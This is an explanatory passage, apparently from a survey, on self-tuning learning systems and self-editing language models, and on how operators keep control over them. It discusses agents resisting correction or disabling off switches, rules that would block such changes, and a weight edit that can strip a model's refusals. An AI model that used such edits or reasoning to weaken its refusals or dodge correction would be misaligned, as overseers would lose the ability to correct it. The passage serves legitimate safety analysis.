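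Agent57 was the first agent to beat the human benchmark in all 57 games; the best earlier agent had beaten it in 52. Badia and colleagues had also improved the network and its training, so the controller accounts for only part of the gain. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) builds on Agent57.

*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) describes a method in which many agents train side by side with different settings. Each agent regularly compares its performance with that of the others. An agent that has fallen behind copies the weights and settings of a better one, changes the settings slightly and continues from there. The process takes no longer than a single training run, but it needs a computer for each agent.

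A small example in the paper shows why the choice of score matters. The true score is 1.2 − (θ₀² + θ₁²), but training can only increase a stand-in, 1.2 − (h₀θ₀² + h₁θ₁²), with settings h₀ and h₁. The weights θ₀ and θ₁ both start at 0.9. An agent with h₀ = 1 and h₁ = 0 moves only θ₀ toward zero, and an agent with the opposite settings moves only θ₁, so each ends up with a true score of about 0.4. If one agent copies the other's weights and receives new settings, it can move the remaining weight toward zero too and approach the maximum score of 1.2.

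An operator can compare agents using a score that ordinary training cannot optimise directly, and could include safety tests in that score. But if the score has a flaw, the agent that exploits the flaw will score highest, and the others will copy both its settings and its weights.

### A learning rule discovered by machine

The systems above adjust numbers within a rule that people wrote. DiscoRL replaces the rule itself with a neural network, as Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) describe in *disco rl*, the project page for their *Nature* article. The network takes in an agent's predictions and rewards and determines how the agent should change its policy and its predictions. The network starts out random. Many agents then learn by this rule in different games, and a meta-gradient adjusts the network so that the agents earn more reward. Some of the predictions have no meaning specified in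 advance, so their meaning can emerge during training.

Several of the same researchers had earlier trained a rule only on toy problems, and it still achieved reasonable results on Atari games (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*). For the 2025 version, the researchers trained one rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and another, Disco103, on 103 games. Oh and colleagues report that these rules matched or beat the best existing algorithms on several benchmarks, including games not used for discovery. Training on more games, and more varied ones, produced stronger rules.

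Discovery on this scale takes a lot of compute. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) reports that Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 specialised processor cores. Gaspard tested a less compute-intensive source of experience, consisting of sixteen games whose dynamics and rewards came from random neural networks. After 224.8 million steps, the rule discovered on these games taught agents better than an untrained rule did on all 26 test games, six of which people had designed.

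Gaspard also compared both discovered rules with DQN, a hand-designed algorithm that combines Q-learning with a neural network. The table shows average scores on the six human-designed games after four million steps, where higher is better.

| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
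| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

Disco103 scored below DQN in four of the six games and above it in Qbert and Seaquest. In Breakout it was hardly better than the untrained rule, even though its training games included Breakout. But Gaspard's set-up differed from the one DiscoRL's developers used. The networks were small and read the console's memory instead of the screen, they trained for much less time, and all the discovered rules had the same learning rate. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how good Disco103 is at its best, but it does show that a rule can do well in one set-up and poorly in another version of the same game.

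The results also varied between repetitions. In Space Invaders, three agents trained with the GREMLIN rule scored between 271 and 284, while the other two scored 19 and 34. An operator who tested the rule on only one agent could have concluded either that it worked well or that it worked badly.

Other agents in the environment may also change the conditions. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) examines Disco103 in cooperative tasks where the team-mate is also learning. Each update to one agent changes the experience from which the other learns, which does not happen in single-agent discovery.

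### Judging a setting too soon

An outer loss has to be measured after a limited number of updates, because running more would take too much computation. This favours settings that improve results quickly. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) show in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* that this bias leads to learning rates that are far too low.

Consider a loss with a steep direction x and a shallow direction y:

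L = ½x² + ½ × 0.01 × y²

Training starts at x = 0 and y = 10, so the loss is 0.5 and all of it comes from y. The measured gradient in the steep direction, x, has random errors with a standard deviation of 1. A step at a learning rate of 0.5 lowers y only to 9.95, while the errors move x enough to raise the expected loss to 0.62. The best rate for a single step is 0.01.

A tuner that always chooses the best rate for the next step never sets it above 0.02 here, and after 1,000 steps the expected loss is still about 0.37. An operator who kept the rate at 0.5 for 900 steps and lowered it to about 0.01 for the last 100 would end with a loss of about 0.005. The high rate looks worse for most of the run because the noise in x hides the progress in y.

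Wu and colleagues prove that looking one step ahead is enough if the loss is equally steep and equally noisy in all directions. It is also enough for a loss of this simple shape if there is no noise. Neural networks usually meet neither condition. In experiments on them, tuners that looked 100 steps ahead still chose learning rates several orders of magnitude too low. Some almost stopped training, and a fixed rate chosen by hand did much better.

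This bias is a problem for an operator even if the outer loss includes human corrections. A correction that needs many updates to take effect looks useless after the first few, and a low learning rate also slows all later corrections.

Looking further ahead reduces the bias but makes the meta-gradient noisier, because each additional update adds randomness. Bonnet, Caron and colleagues (2021), in *One Step at a Time*, measured both effects with an agent that learned the game Snake and tuned four of its own settings, including the discount factor and the entropy coefficient. The highest possible return in the game was 143.

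| Updates the tuner looks ahead | Final return | Noise in the meta-gradient |
|---|---|---|
| none (fixed settings) | 67 | – |
| 1 | 85 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 114 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 97 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 86 | 23.5 |
| 1 to 3, averaged | 115 | 1.7 |
| 1 to 5, averaged | 113 | 2.6 |

The averages in the last two rows give more weight to shorter look-aheads. For three updates, the weights are about 47%, 32% and 21%. This weighting kept the benefit of looking ahead with much less noise. The results come from three repetitions of one small game, so the best number of updates may differ elsewhere. *Self-Supervised Auxiliary Task Discovery for Stable Reinforcement Learning in Stock Trading* (2026) also lets the outer loss look ahead over several updates, so that a trading agent can evaluate its auxiliary learning tasks by their longer-term effect.

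Population-based training has a similar weakness because it copies whichever agents are currently ahead. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) notes that this can lower performance later in training and produce a worse result than a good hand-chosen schedule.

### A rule nobody can read

Langlois and Everitt could predict which algorithms would disable an off switch because they knew what each one optimises. DiscoRL's rule has no formula that researchers could inspect in the same way. Oh and colleagues found that some of the rule's predictions anticipate large rewards or changes in the agent's policy entropy. This helps explain why the rule works, but not how an agent trained with it would react to an operator's override.

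The discovery process selects rules that increase reward in the training games. If an operator interrupted agents during discovery and this reduced their reward, the process might favour rules that teach agents to avoid interruption. If nobody interrupted them, the rule's effect on how agents respond to interruption would be accidental. An operator could test agents trained with the rule on the off-switch gridworld, but the uneven results across Gaspard's games suggest that success there would be weak evidence about other environments.

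A discovered rule has one advantage for oversight, which is that its own weights stay fixed while it trains new agents, so everyone can test the same rule. The self-tuning agents of Zahavy and colleagues keep changing their settings, in patterns that differ between games and that nobody would have designed by hand. But these agents use a readable formula, and an operator can record every setting at every step.

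### The case for self-tuning

Settings chosen by hand are often poor. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, the ordinary Atari agent performed better with a discount factor of 0.995 than with the earlier 0.99. Agent57's predecessor divided its time equally among all its exploration policies and played the game Surround about as badly as a random player, while a related agent without these policies achieved the best possible score. In Verma's experiments with a search agent, no fixed entropy bonus prevented both collapse and noise. In each case the operator had full control of the setting but did not know the right value, and sometimes no single value was right throughout training.

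Self-tuning can also make training more stable. Jaderberg and colleagues report stable training of generative adversarial networks, pairs of networks that learn by competing. Zahavy and colleagues varied two hand-set values in five Atari games. STACX did better than the baseline in 72% of the combinations for one value and 80% for the other, and bad values harmed STACX less. Self-tuning also raised the average score from 195 to 295 out of 1,000 on simulated robots with delayed actions, noise and stuck sensors.

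Better scores do not prove that every change an agent makes to its settings was useful. Still, an operator who rejects self-tuning gives up some performance and perhaps some reliability. An unstable agent is also hard to oversee, because the operator cannot predict what it will do after the next update.

### Control over the outer objective and the permitted ranges

When an agent tunes its own learning rate, the value the operator enters is only a starting point, which the tuner begins to change at the next update. An operator who alone can edit the configuration file therefore no longer has sole control of the learning rate. Control moves to whoever chooses the outer objective and the ranges the tuner may use. In a company, these may be engineers whose job is to improve benchmark scores rather than the people responsible for the agent's safety.

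The outer objective may give the operator better control than the settings it replaces, because the operator can use it to specify what the agent should achieve. For example, it can measure how the agent responds to a standard set of corrections as well as task reward. But the tuner will exploit any gap in that measure, and corrections that the test does not cover can still lose influence. The operator should also choose the data for the outer loss. In most of these systems, the agent's own behaviour generates the data, so situations that the agent avoids have no effect on its settings.

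Limiting the range of settings an agent can choose also offers protection when the outer objective is wrong. Agent57's controller can choose badly, but only from 32 combinations, all of which an operator could test in advance. With a continuous range, the operator can test only the two ends and some values in between. A minimum rate for learning from correction and a maximum rate for learning the task would have protected the supervisor's influence over the delivery robot.

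A narrow range may reduce performance, but a wide one can let the agent choose settings for which a guarantee no longer holds. One theorem of Zahavy and colleagues guarantees that the agent's value estimates converge if one setting is at least as large as another. When they let STACX choose both settings freely, it met this condition 91% of the time, and the theorem did not apply for the remaining 9%. Its median score was slightly lower, at 353%.

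## Models that change their own weights

A self-tuning agent adjusts a few numbers in an otherwise fixed learning procedure. Some newer systems leave more of the procedure to the model. Memory layers compute a learning rate for every token they process, some language models write their own training data, and in November 2026 two research groups let models edit their own weights directly. To control such a system, an operator has to decide what the model may change and which changes take effect.

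### Memory layers that compute their own learning rate

A standard language model keeps its weights fixed while it reads. It relates each token to earlier ones through a mechanism called attention, whose cost grows with the square of the text's length. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, combine attention over recent text with a long-term memory, a small neural network whose weights change as the model reads. The memory M learns to return a certain value when it receives a certain key, and the model computes both from the current token x_t. The loss ℓ measures how far off the memory's answer is. With letters chosen to fit the earlier formulas, the update is

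S_t = μ_t S_{t−1} − η_t ∇ℓ(M_{t−1}; x_t)

M_t = (1 − f_t) M_{t−1} + S_t

The gradient ∇ℓ is large when a token doesn't fit what the memory already holds, so Behrouz and colleagues treat it as a measure of surprise. The other three quantities are gates, which the model computes for each token. The gate η_t is the learning rate, and f_t is the share of the memory that the model erases. The gate μ_t determines how much earlier surprise carries over, so that the memory also stores what comes just after a surprising passage. The rule amounts to gradient descent with momentum and weight decay, as in ordinary training, except that the model computes the settings from the text.

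Ordinary training determines how the model turns a token into gate values. The operator can test and freeze that computation, but doesn't choose the learning rate for each sentence. Suppose a long document begins with an instruction that has left the attention window and survives only in the memory. If f_t averages 0.001, about 61% of the trace remains after 500 tokens, but if it averages 0.01, less than 1% remains. If η_t was close to zero when the model read the instruction, the memory hardly stored it at all.

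The operator can at least record the gates. *Decision Titan* (2026), which uses this kind of memory in a reinforcement-learning agent, plots all three at every step of a maze task with waiting phases of up to 100 steps. To interpret the record, the operator must know exactly how the model computes the gates. *Titans Revisited* (2025) reports that the original Titans paper came without code and left several design choices open, which made its results hard to reproduce.

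Later designs also let the model change how it computes the gates. *Nested Learning* (2025) presents Hope, which combines a self-modifying version of Titans with a larger memory whose blocks update at different frequencies. *VisionHOPE* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to images. Its five memories hold content and produce the keys, values, learning rate and retention rate. As the network scans an image, all five change by the same rule, so the learning rate also controls how fast the memory that produces it changes.

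This feedback can make the memories grow out of control. If every quantity is a single number, each step multiplies every memory by

α − η k (2k − v)

where α is the share retained, η the learning rate, k the key and v the value. With α at 0.9, η at 0.8, k at 1 and v at −1, the factor is −1.5. If these values stayed the same, the memories would be 58 times as large after ten steps. Peng and colleagues therefore limit the learning rate to roughly (1 − α) / |k − v|, which is 0.05 here and changes the factor to 0.75. They prove that this limit and a second one together prevent any step from amplifying the memories.

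The limits keep the network stable, but they don't determine whether the memories retain what an operator considers important. A simpler safeguard is to reset the memories after each image or conversation, so that a bad update cannot carry over to the next one.

### A model that writes its own training data

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) describes SEAL, a method in which a model is given a new text or task and writes a "self-edit" containing data for its own training and sometimes training settings. Software then uses the self-edit to train a low-rank adapter and tests the adapted model. In an outer loop, the researchers sample several self-edits, keep those that improved the test result and train the model to write more like them.

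In one experiment, a model with 1 billion parameters had to solve coloured-grid puzzles from a few examples. Its self-edit specified how to vary the examples, for instance by rotating them, and set the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. The researchers tested five self-edits on each of eight new puzzles. Before the outer loop, 8 of 40 self-edits (20%) led to a correct answer, and afterwards 29 of 40 (72.5%) did. A configuration designed by people solved all the puzzles, but the researchers had selected only puzzles that a good configuration could solve.

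In a second experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters had to learn encyclopaedia passages and then answer questions about them without seeing the passages again. The model wrote statements that followed from each passage, and the researchers set the learning rate. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Training data | One passage | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| none | 32.7 | 32.7 |
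| passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| passage and the model's statements, before the outer loop | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| passage and statements by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| passage and the model's statements, after the outer loop | 47.0 | 43.8 |

The model thus learned to write better training material for itself than a much larger model wrote for it. But when it learned passages one after another, its accuracy on earlier ones gradually declined. The outer loop rewarded only performance on the new material, and Zweiger and colleagues suggest penalising drops in accuracy on old material.

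An operator would need a similar penalty for lost refusals. In the DataRx experiments, the higher of two learning rates usually improved task results but weakened refusals more. A model that chooses its own learning rate and is rewarded only for task results could learn to choose the higher one. Reading a self-edit before training is not enough, because harmless-looking data can also weaken refusals. Testing is slow, since training and evaluating each self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds even for these small models.

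### Editing weights without training

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, its graded answers to practice maths problems and let it read and overwrite its own weights with Python code. The model could also run itself up to 20 times per session to compare edited and unedited weights or to examine its internal signals. The software blocked gradients and optimisers, so the edits did not depend on a learning rate, and an operator could not have stopped them by setting one to zero.

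In the main series of eight sessions, the software tested each proposed edit once on reserved problems, and the model then submitted or withdrew it. The model withdrew in five sessions and submitted an edit in three. Two of the submitted edits clearly improved accuracy on 490 problems that no session had seen, by 4.0 and 6.6 points from a baseline of 57.2%. Each session started from the original weights, so these gains did not build on one another.

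The original model lost many answers because it kept writing until it reached the limit of 16,384 tokens. In one case it repeated the same sentence 549 times. The model's best edit to its own weights reduced such failures by adding 0.5 to a single number, the time-step bias, in every linear-attention layer. This bias feeds into the layer's forgetting gate, and raising it makes the layer forget earlier text faster.

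Smaller models from the same family did badly. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edits, and the 4-billion-parameter model withdrew its edits after they failed every test. The 9-billion-parameter model submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. It had tested the edit only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests could not reveal a drop in accuracy.

Fan and colleagues also wrote noise into one block of a copy of the large model, after which the copy solved no problems. The intact model found the damaged block and restored the copy's accuracy to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the original, but its repair also changed 19 other blocks. When the researchers applied only the change to the damaged block, accuracy rose to 55.0%, so the other changes had done harm that the model's own tests did not show.

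Even a small edit can matter. In an earlier session, the model gained 1.1 points by weakening one direction in its internal signals by 5% at a single layer, which changed the two affected blocks by 0.6% and 0.1% of their size. Researchers have used the same kind of edit to remove refusals, a method introduced in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), which Fan and colleagues cite. A model with this tool could weaken its own refusals with an equally simple program, even by accident.

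### Safeguards for repeated editing

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Recursive Self-Editing*, let the edited model write the next edit. Their system, SelfWrite, ran for five generations on Qwen3.8-27B. In each generation the model answered 500 new maths problems, studied its mistakes and, in eight separate sessions, wrote programs that each built one edit. The system has these safeguards:

- Sandbox: the programs have no network access and can read only the problems released for study.
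- Size caps: in each block of weights, an edit may have a rank of at most 64 and a size of at most 10% of the block's.
- Hidden tests: software grades every edit on 500 problems that the model never sees, and adopts the best edit only if it scores higher than the current model.
- Stored edits: each adopted edit remains on file as a short program and a low-rank matrix, so a person can inspect or reverse it.

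Accuracy on the hidden tests rose from 73.95% to 76.45%. The first four generations added 1.20, 0.50, 0.10 and 0.70 points, and the fifth added nothing. On 500 further problems not used in the selection, accuracy rose from 76.30% to 77.75%.

The acceptance rule is lenient. The model answers each hidden problem four times, so the third generation's gain of 0.10 points is two more correct answers out of 2,000. If eight worthless edits each had an independent, even chance of beating the current model, at least one would do so 99.6% of the time. One would also expect the smaller gain on the further problems if edits were selected partly by luck. An operator could require a minimum gain, or test the winning edit again on new problems.

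The size cap applies to each generation separately, so five edits at the limit could together change a block by up to 61% of its original size, just as small steps add up under a trust region. The cap also allows edits many times larger than the one that gained Fan and colleagues' model 1.1 points, so it offers little protection against a small edit in a harmful direction.

If a model's edits to its own weights are stored, they are much easier to reverse than ordinary training. Reversing all of them restores the original model. Removing only one early edit has less predictable effects, because the model wrote the later edits for weights that already included it.

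The hidden tests contain only maths problems, so an edit that improved the model's maths would pass even if it weakened refusals. Fan and colleagues recommend evaluating every new version for safety as well as task performance, and having a person confirm it before use.

### When a rational agent has reason to modify itself

These language models edited themselves because researchers asked them to. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a rational agent would modify itself without being asked. The agent has a utility function, which scores outcomes, and can replace either this function or its policy at any step. The paper does not count ordinary learning as self-modification, because a fixed rule such as Q-learning already specifies how the agent responds to every possible history.

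The answer depends on how the agent evaluates the future:

| Agent | Scores the future with | Expects to act by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the utility function it will have then | its current policy | adopts a utility function that gives every outcome the top score |
| Ignorant | its current utility function | its current policy | is indifferent to self-modification and may damage itself by accident |
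| Realistic | its current utility function | the policy it will have then | makes only changes that are harmless by its current utility function |

The realistic agent values an action a after history h as

Q(h, a) = E[ u(h′) + γ V^{π′}(h′) ]

where u is its current utility function, h′ the history one step later, γ the discount factor and π′ the policy that a puts in place. V^{π′} is the value of continuing with that policy, still measured by u. If π′ would do worse by this measure, the action has a lower value and the agent does not choose it.

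In the paper's example, a chess program discovers a command that sets its utility to the maximum whatever happens on the board. The hedonistic agent uses the command, but the realistic agent doesn't, because its future self would then play worse chess. The theorem does not rule out the realistic agent tampering with the program that reports who won.

However, Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent given the wrong utility function will resist its designers' attempts to change it. If learning is supposed to alter the utility function, the agent has reason to modify itself so that it no longer learns. It may also stop exploring, because exploration usually lowers expected utility. For the parcel robot, the dock route is worth 5 at an exploration rate of 0.1 and 10 at a rate of zero. A robot that knew these values and could edit its own exploration rate would set it to zero.

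Under this theory, the agent has no reason to remove learning in general, since better knowledge of the roads, for example, helps a delivery robot do what it already values. The problem arises only with corrections that conflict with the agent's current utility function, and those may be the ones an operator most needs. The theorems also assume an ideal agent that knows the effect of every possible change to itself. Qwen3.5-27B had to try edits to learn their effects, and most of them failed.

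### A limit on what an agent can become

An agent with no reason to resist correction can still change itself so much that corrections no longer teach it anything general. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) use statistical learning theory to identify when this happens. Their analysis is based on capacity, the largest number of examples that a family of models can label in every possible way.

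Suppose an agent sorts numbers into two classes by the sign of a polynomial. With polynomials of degree 3, the capacity is 4. If the agent adds terms until it reaches degree 9, the capacity is 10, so it can satisfy any ten corrections, even random ones. Its success on those ten is therefore no evidence that it will handle an eleventh correctly.

Under the theorem, an agent can be guaranteed to learn from every possible source of data if and only if all the models it could reach through its own modifications form a family of finite capacity K. It isn't enough for each modification to lead to a family of finite capacity, because the combined capacity of these families may have no upper limit.

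To stay within the limit, Wang and colleagues propose a Two-Gate rule. One gate requires the new model to belong to a family, fixed in advance, whose capacity is at most K. The other requires it to do better on separate validation data by a sufficient margin:

error(new) ≤ error(old) − (2b + τ), with b ≈ √[(K + log(1/δ)) / n]

Here n is the number of validation examples, δ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails, and τ is the minimum reduction in true error that the operator requires. With high probability, every edit that passes both gates reduces the true error by at least τ.

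The margin is hard to meet with a small validation set. If the constant hidden in the approximation is 1, K is 10 and δ is 0.05, then with 500 validation examples an edit must reduce the error by more than 32 percentage points. With a million examples, a reduction of 0.7 points plus τ is enough. SelfWrite also used 500 problems, but it accepted any gain above zero.

The bound is of little practical use for large language models. A 27-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights has only finitely many possible settings, so editing its weights never takes it outside a finite family. But the capacity of that family can be as high as 432 billion, and the margin would exceed 100% unless the operator had more validation examples than that. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large networks often learn far better than such worst-case bounds suggest. Their proofs also assume that all data come independently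 from one unchanging source, while an agent in use influences the data it sees.

Changing the learning rate does not enlarge the family of models, so this alone cannot take an agent across the limit. It can still make the agent fit its training data too closely. For a simple form of gradient descent, Wang and colleagues bound the expected gap between training error and true error by a constant times

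M e^{βM} / m

where M is the sum of all learning rates used, m the number of training examples and β a measure of how curved the error surface is. With β at 1, doubling M from 1 to 2 multiplies the bound by 5.4. An operator could therefore cap the sum and leave the schedule to the agent. However, the theorem doesn't cover schedules that respond sensitively to the training data, and meta-gradient tuners produce schedules of that kind.

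The paper also proves that an agent that always makes the change it rates highest can cross the limit if its utility function includes a direct bonus for greater capacity. Without the bonus, an agent whose capacity has no cap may cross the limit, but the theory doesn't show that it will.

### The argument for teachability

The same three researchers developed these ideas into an argument about safety in the 2026 paper that proposed measuring a model's response to correction. Wang and colleagues call a self-modifying agent teachable if, after any sequence of changes it is allowed to make, it can still take in new human information and use it in its decisions. Their argument has roughly these steps:

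1. Human feedback, written principles and safety training work only if the agent can still learn from them.
2. A self-modifying agent can change what it is able to represent, how strongly it responds to evidence and which further changes it accepts.
3. Tests of behaviour examine the current agent. Two agents can behave alike in a test and respond differently to later correction.
4. Correction can reduce the agent's expected utility, so an agent that selects changes by utility may have an incentive to weaken the effect of correction.
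5. Beyond a certain point, additional feedback may no longer restore the agent's ability to learn from it.

They conclude that a safe agent must behave acceptably now and also remain teachable.

The first step is convincing for any operator who relies on further training, although filters and access limits would still work on an agent that no longer learns. The second is more than hypothetical, given systems such as SEAL and SelfWrite. Experiments on loss of plasticity support the third, since networks with similar test results can differ in how fast they learn. The fifth is weaker for an operator who can restore an earlier version of the agent. Most disagreement will probably be about the fourth step, which Wang and colleagues propose as a hypothesis.

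### A floor, two gates and a reserve

Wang and colleagues want the system to reject any change that would push the agent's response to correction below a minimum, which they call a learnability floor. This requirement would be the new second gate in the Two-Gate rule, alongside the requirement that a change maintain or improve utility.

For example, suppose a standard set of corrections raises compliance with a privacy rule by 70 percentage points, and the operator sets the floor at 60. A change that improves task results but lowers the gain from correction to 65 points would pass, but a later change that lowered it to 58 would fail. The fixed floor stops small losses from adding up to a large one. If the gate instead compared each version only with the previous one and tolerated a loss of 2 points, ten changes could reduce the gain from 70 points to 50.

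The second gate takes more work than a test of behaviour, because the operator has to train a copy of every candidate and measure what the copy has learned. The measurement also has to be precise. If the gain from correction varies by 5 points between repetitions, a single test is not enough to distinguish a gain of 58 from one of 62.

The second proposal is a plasticity reserve, capacity for learning that ordinary training may not use. It could be a low-rank adapter that only corrections may change. If an agent falls below the floor anyway, the operator could add a new adapter or reset part of the network, but would then have to check that the change had not damaged anything else.

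A reserve keeps capacity available for corrections but does not guarantee that they will affect the agent's behavior. In the two-channel delivery robot example, fixing the learning rate for corrections was not enough, because the tuner could still raise the rate for the task. Ordinary training could likewise change the rest of the network until it outweighed the adapter. The operator would have to test the complete agent, not just the reserve.

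Both gates are useless if the agent can rewrite them. An agent that selects changes by utility would have the same reason to loosen a gate as to weaken the corrections the gate protects. Wang and colleagues list possible protections, including outside approval, hardware limits, monitors that the agent cannot alter and a sandbox for proposed changes. Another is to let the agent modify the gate only if the new gate enforces the same limits. Something must then check that modification. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 paper that they do not fully solve this regress.

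In SelfWrite, the gate is ordinary software outside the model. As long as the sandbox holds, the model cannot read the hidden problems or grade its own edits. In Fan and colleagues' repair experiment, the undamaged weights were on the same disk, and the software did not block access to files. The researchers checked afterwards and found that none of the model's code had opened them. The separation held in those sessions, but it depended on the model's behavior.

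### Do agents harden themselves against correction?

Wang and colleagues' small classifier, which gained slightly less from correction after longer training, does not show whether agents tend to weaken correction, because it did not modify itself or choose to continue training. One version stopped at a set limit on the sum of its learning rates, and the other went past it:

| Measure | Training stopped at the limit | Training continued |
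|---|---|---|
| Sum of learning rates | 2.40 | 5.76 |
| Gap between test and training loss | 0.030 ± 0.034 | 0.058 ± 0.037 |
| Accuracy gain from correction | 0.0050 ± 0.0039 | 0.0044 ± 0.0033 |
| Gain per unit of weight change | 0.0796 ± 0.0520 | 0.0610 ± 0.0390 |

The error ranges overlap for all three results, although the differences go in the expected direction.

The theorems of Everitt and colleagues support the claim better, because a realistic agent has reason to resist corrections that would change its goals. But the theorems concern agents that take their own modifications into account when planning, and none of the self-editing systems above has been shown to do that.

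Meta-SAC is the closest example among trained systems, although nobody was trying to correct that agent. Its tuner reduced exploration once exploration had stopped helping, without any plan to resist people.

The self-editing language models provide no evidence on whether a model would learn to weaken human corrections. Their sessions contained no corrections that lowered the score, so the models had nothing to gain from weakening them. SEAL's loss of earlier knowledge is ordinary forgetting, and the model could still learn new passages. SelfWrite's gate checks only maths, so the model could by chance become harder or easier to correct.

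With existing tools, researchers could run a system like SelfWrite twice, once on a task where human corrections reduce the score and once with corrections that do not affect it. After each generation, they would train a copy of the model on the same new corrections and measure how much it improves. If the improvement shrank consistently more in the first run, this would be evidence that self-editing under pressure for reward makes a model less able to learn from corrections. If it shrank equally in both, a general loss of plasticity would be the more likely cause. A learnability floor would be useful in either case.

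## Who holds the settings once a system is in use

During training, whoever runs the computers controls every setting. After release, customers and users can also influence how the system behaves, and if it keeps learning, they influence what it learns. How much control the operator retains depends largely on where the system stores what it has learned and who can change that store.

### Train, freeze, test, release

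Developers of large language models usually train a model, freeze its weights, test it and then release it. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes this order. Developers may collect user feedback, but they use it to train a new version, which they test before it replaces the old one. Each version's test results therefore apply for as long as it is in use.

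A system that learns continually is still being trained while people use it. The Initiative's example is a coding assistant that updates its weights whenever a programmer accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. After six months it is no longer the model the evaluators tested, although nobody decided to release a new version. Its refusals could weaken even if nobody attacks it. If most users who object to a refusal have a legitimate reason, an assistant that learns from user satisfaction will learn to give in when somebody objects.

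Control of the learning rate would help only partly, because it lets the developer set how fast the assistant changes, but the direction of change still depends on users' reactions. Suppose the assistant at first gives in to 5% of objections, and each satisfied user raises the odds of its giving in by 0.1%. After 3,000 satisfied users, it gives in to 51% of objections. If the developer cuts the learning rate so that each satisfied user raises the odds by only 0.01%, the assistant gives in to 6.6% of objections after 3,000 satisfied users, but still reaches 51% after 30,000.

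### Four kinds of system

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes frozen systems from three levels of continual learning, according to where the system keeps what it learns. The last column of this table adds typical settings at each level.

| Level | What carries over | Typical settings |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | nothing | sampling temperature |
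| 1: within a session | the conversation so far, until the session ends | how much text the system can take in, when it shortens or drops older text |
| 2: stored memory | notes, documents or skills kept outside the weights | what it may store and for how long, how much it retrieves, who shares the memory |
| 3: changing weights | changes to the model itself | learning rate, entropy bonus, limits on distance, frequency of updates, choice of training data |

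A product can combine several levels, in which case the operator has to manage the settings of each.

A learning rate exists only at the third level. When a system learns by storing memories, no setting scales the effect of a single experience. The system either saves a note or doesn't, and one note can reverse its behaviour, as when Gallego's agents learned to avoid the whisky after a single round. But stored notes are easier to remove than changes to a model's weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that an operator can delete a harmful document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. Restoring an earlier version of the weights also removes the useful lessons learned since then.

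Pacchiardi and colleagues say the first two levels are already in wide use and the third is a subject of research. The legal scholar Daniel Wilf-Townsend likewise wrote in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (2025) that no laboratory had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use. Companies are working on such models. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said Google was exploring whether models can keep learning after their training ends, according to Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing*.

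Some narrower products already change very often. Wilf-Townsend mentions Cursor, a coding-assistant company that updates its Tab model several times a day. Such a company still decides when each update takes effect, but has little time to test it. At four updates a day, two newer versions would be out by the time a twelve-hour safety test finished.

### Testing a system that keeps changing

Testing a general-purpose system after every update is not feasible, especially if it learns separately for each user. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose putting a system through long simulated use before release, with ordinary and hostile users and different kinds of feedback. At regular intervals, testers would suspend learning and measure what the system can do and how it tends to behave. If the system learns by changing its weights, this means setting the learning rate to zero so that it doesn't learn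 from the test. The results would be used to train a monitor that forecasts how a released copy is likely to develop.

Such forecasts can fail if small differences between two copies grow with every update. In a very simple case, with one weight and a loss of ½cθ², two copies that learn from the same data move apart or together by a fixed factor:

new distance = |1 − ηc| × old distance

If c is 1 and the learning rate η is 0.1, the distance shrinks by 10% at each update. At a rate of 2.1, it grows by 10% at each update and is almost 14,000 times as large after 100 updates. An operator can prevent this growth by keeping the rate below 2/c. In a real network, c differs between directions and changes as the network learns, so the operator does not know a single safe limit in advance.

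A system may also have several stable patterns of behaviour, and simulated use may never lead it into the one that real users lead it into. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that proving the absence of such a problem is much harder than proving its existence, which takes only one example. They recommend that developers design systems whose updates make differences shrink, and add automatic circuit-breakers that pause learning or roll it back.

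### Does the developer lose the last word?

An essay on language-model agents, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, argues that continual learning would remove an advantage that safety measures have had so far, which is that developers can apply them last and then freeze the weights to preserve the effect of safety training. An agent that learns on the job keeps training after release. That training rewards it for doing the job well, using data that nobody has selected with safety in mind.

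The essay compares this with people who report their hours less honestly when paid by the hour. It also mentions an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI writing. The agent learned to do what its task rewarded, which many teachers would not have wanted.

If developers lost final control over these settings, two other safeguards would weaken. Some developers remove dangerous information from a model's training data, but an agent that learns after release could acquire it from users. A malicious user could supply it one piece at a time, which is harder to detect than a complete dataset sent to a fine-tuning service. Tests before release would also become less informative, because evaluators would struggle to reproduce memory built up over months of work.

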